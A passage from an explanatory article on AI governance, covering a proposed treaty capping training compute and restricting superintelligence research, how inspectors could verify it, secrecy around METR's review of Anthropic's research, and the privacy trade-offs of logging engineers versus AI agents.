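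The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which ControlAI would require a training licence. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A developer couldn't repeat the training run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A hundred H100 chips at full speed would reach the 10^22 threshold for monitoring in about 28 hours.

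Limits on computing become less effective as software improves. If software kept improving by a factor of 2.5 a year, then after about 18 months a training run at the legal maximum could produce a model like DeepSeek-R1. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on better algorithms. It would also restrict research that makes the treaty harder to verify, which might include ways to train powerful models without the specialised chips that inspectors track.

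Unlike a ban on AI improving AI, the treaty would forbid this research whoever did it, so inspectors would not have to determine whether a person or an AI agent had led the work. They would still have to decide whether a project was the forbidden kind of research, and many useful improvements to existing products would be hard to classify.

The treaty's limits on training and on research need different kinds of verification. Frontier training requires thousands of expensive chips from a small number of suppliers, so governments can find existing chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Inspectors could distinguish training from inference (running an existing model). Research on algorithms leaves less physical evidence, so Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and other methods. These seem much weaker, especially in a country where speaking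 to foreign inspectors could ruin someone's life. If AI agents do most of the research, there will also be fewer people to interview.

The United States and China would each be able to check the other independently, including through their intelligence agencies. IFP also wants American agencies to collect more information on Chinese AI companies, their executives and their computer systems. Spying could reveal a secret project that inspectors weren't allowed to visit, but it would make Chinese companies more reluctant to admit inspectors, because the inspectors might also be collecting commercial secrets.

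Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now. They acknowledge that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will to adopt it doesn't exist. They also accept that it would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up America's technological lead, creating some opportunities for authoritarian control and risking leaks of sensitive information during inspections. They think the danger of human extinction justifies these drawbacks, but someone who only wanted a short slowdown could reasonably find them too great.

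### Trade secrets and surveillance

Secrecy about AI research can have a legitimate safety purpose. McCandlish accepts that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argues that revealing exactly what had sped up Anthropic's research would show others how to speed up theirs. That could worsen the danger METR was investigating. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial advantage, and an outsider can't tell which passages were removed mainly for that reason.

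IFP thinks companies exaggerate the risk of disclosing general information about the science of AI, because the leading American and Chinese developers probably know most of it already. But IFP would keep some cutting-edge breakthroughs from the public. A law could similarly let inspectors see all the evidence, while the public gets their conclusions and a description of anything withheld. The inspectors, not the company, should decide whether the published version gives a fair account.

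Each outsider with access also adds a risk of leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that held secrets from every leading AI company would be a more attractive target than any single company. Inspectors could reduce this risk by examining records on each company's premises and taking away only their findings.

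Monitoring people is harder to justify than monitoring agents. Logging everything engineers say to one another invades their privacy, whereas logging everything an agent does invades nobody's if the agent works only on training code. Logging conversations may also silence the whistleblowers that inspectors depend on, because an employee won't report a violation through a channel her manager can read. Investigators should therefore start with permits, computing records and code. They should read private messages only when they have specific grounds for suspicion, and a single alarm with a one in 22 chance of being real is not enough.
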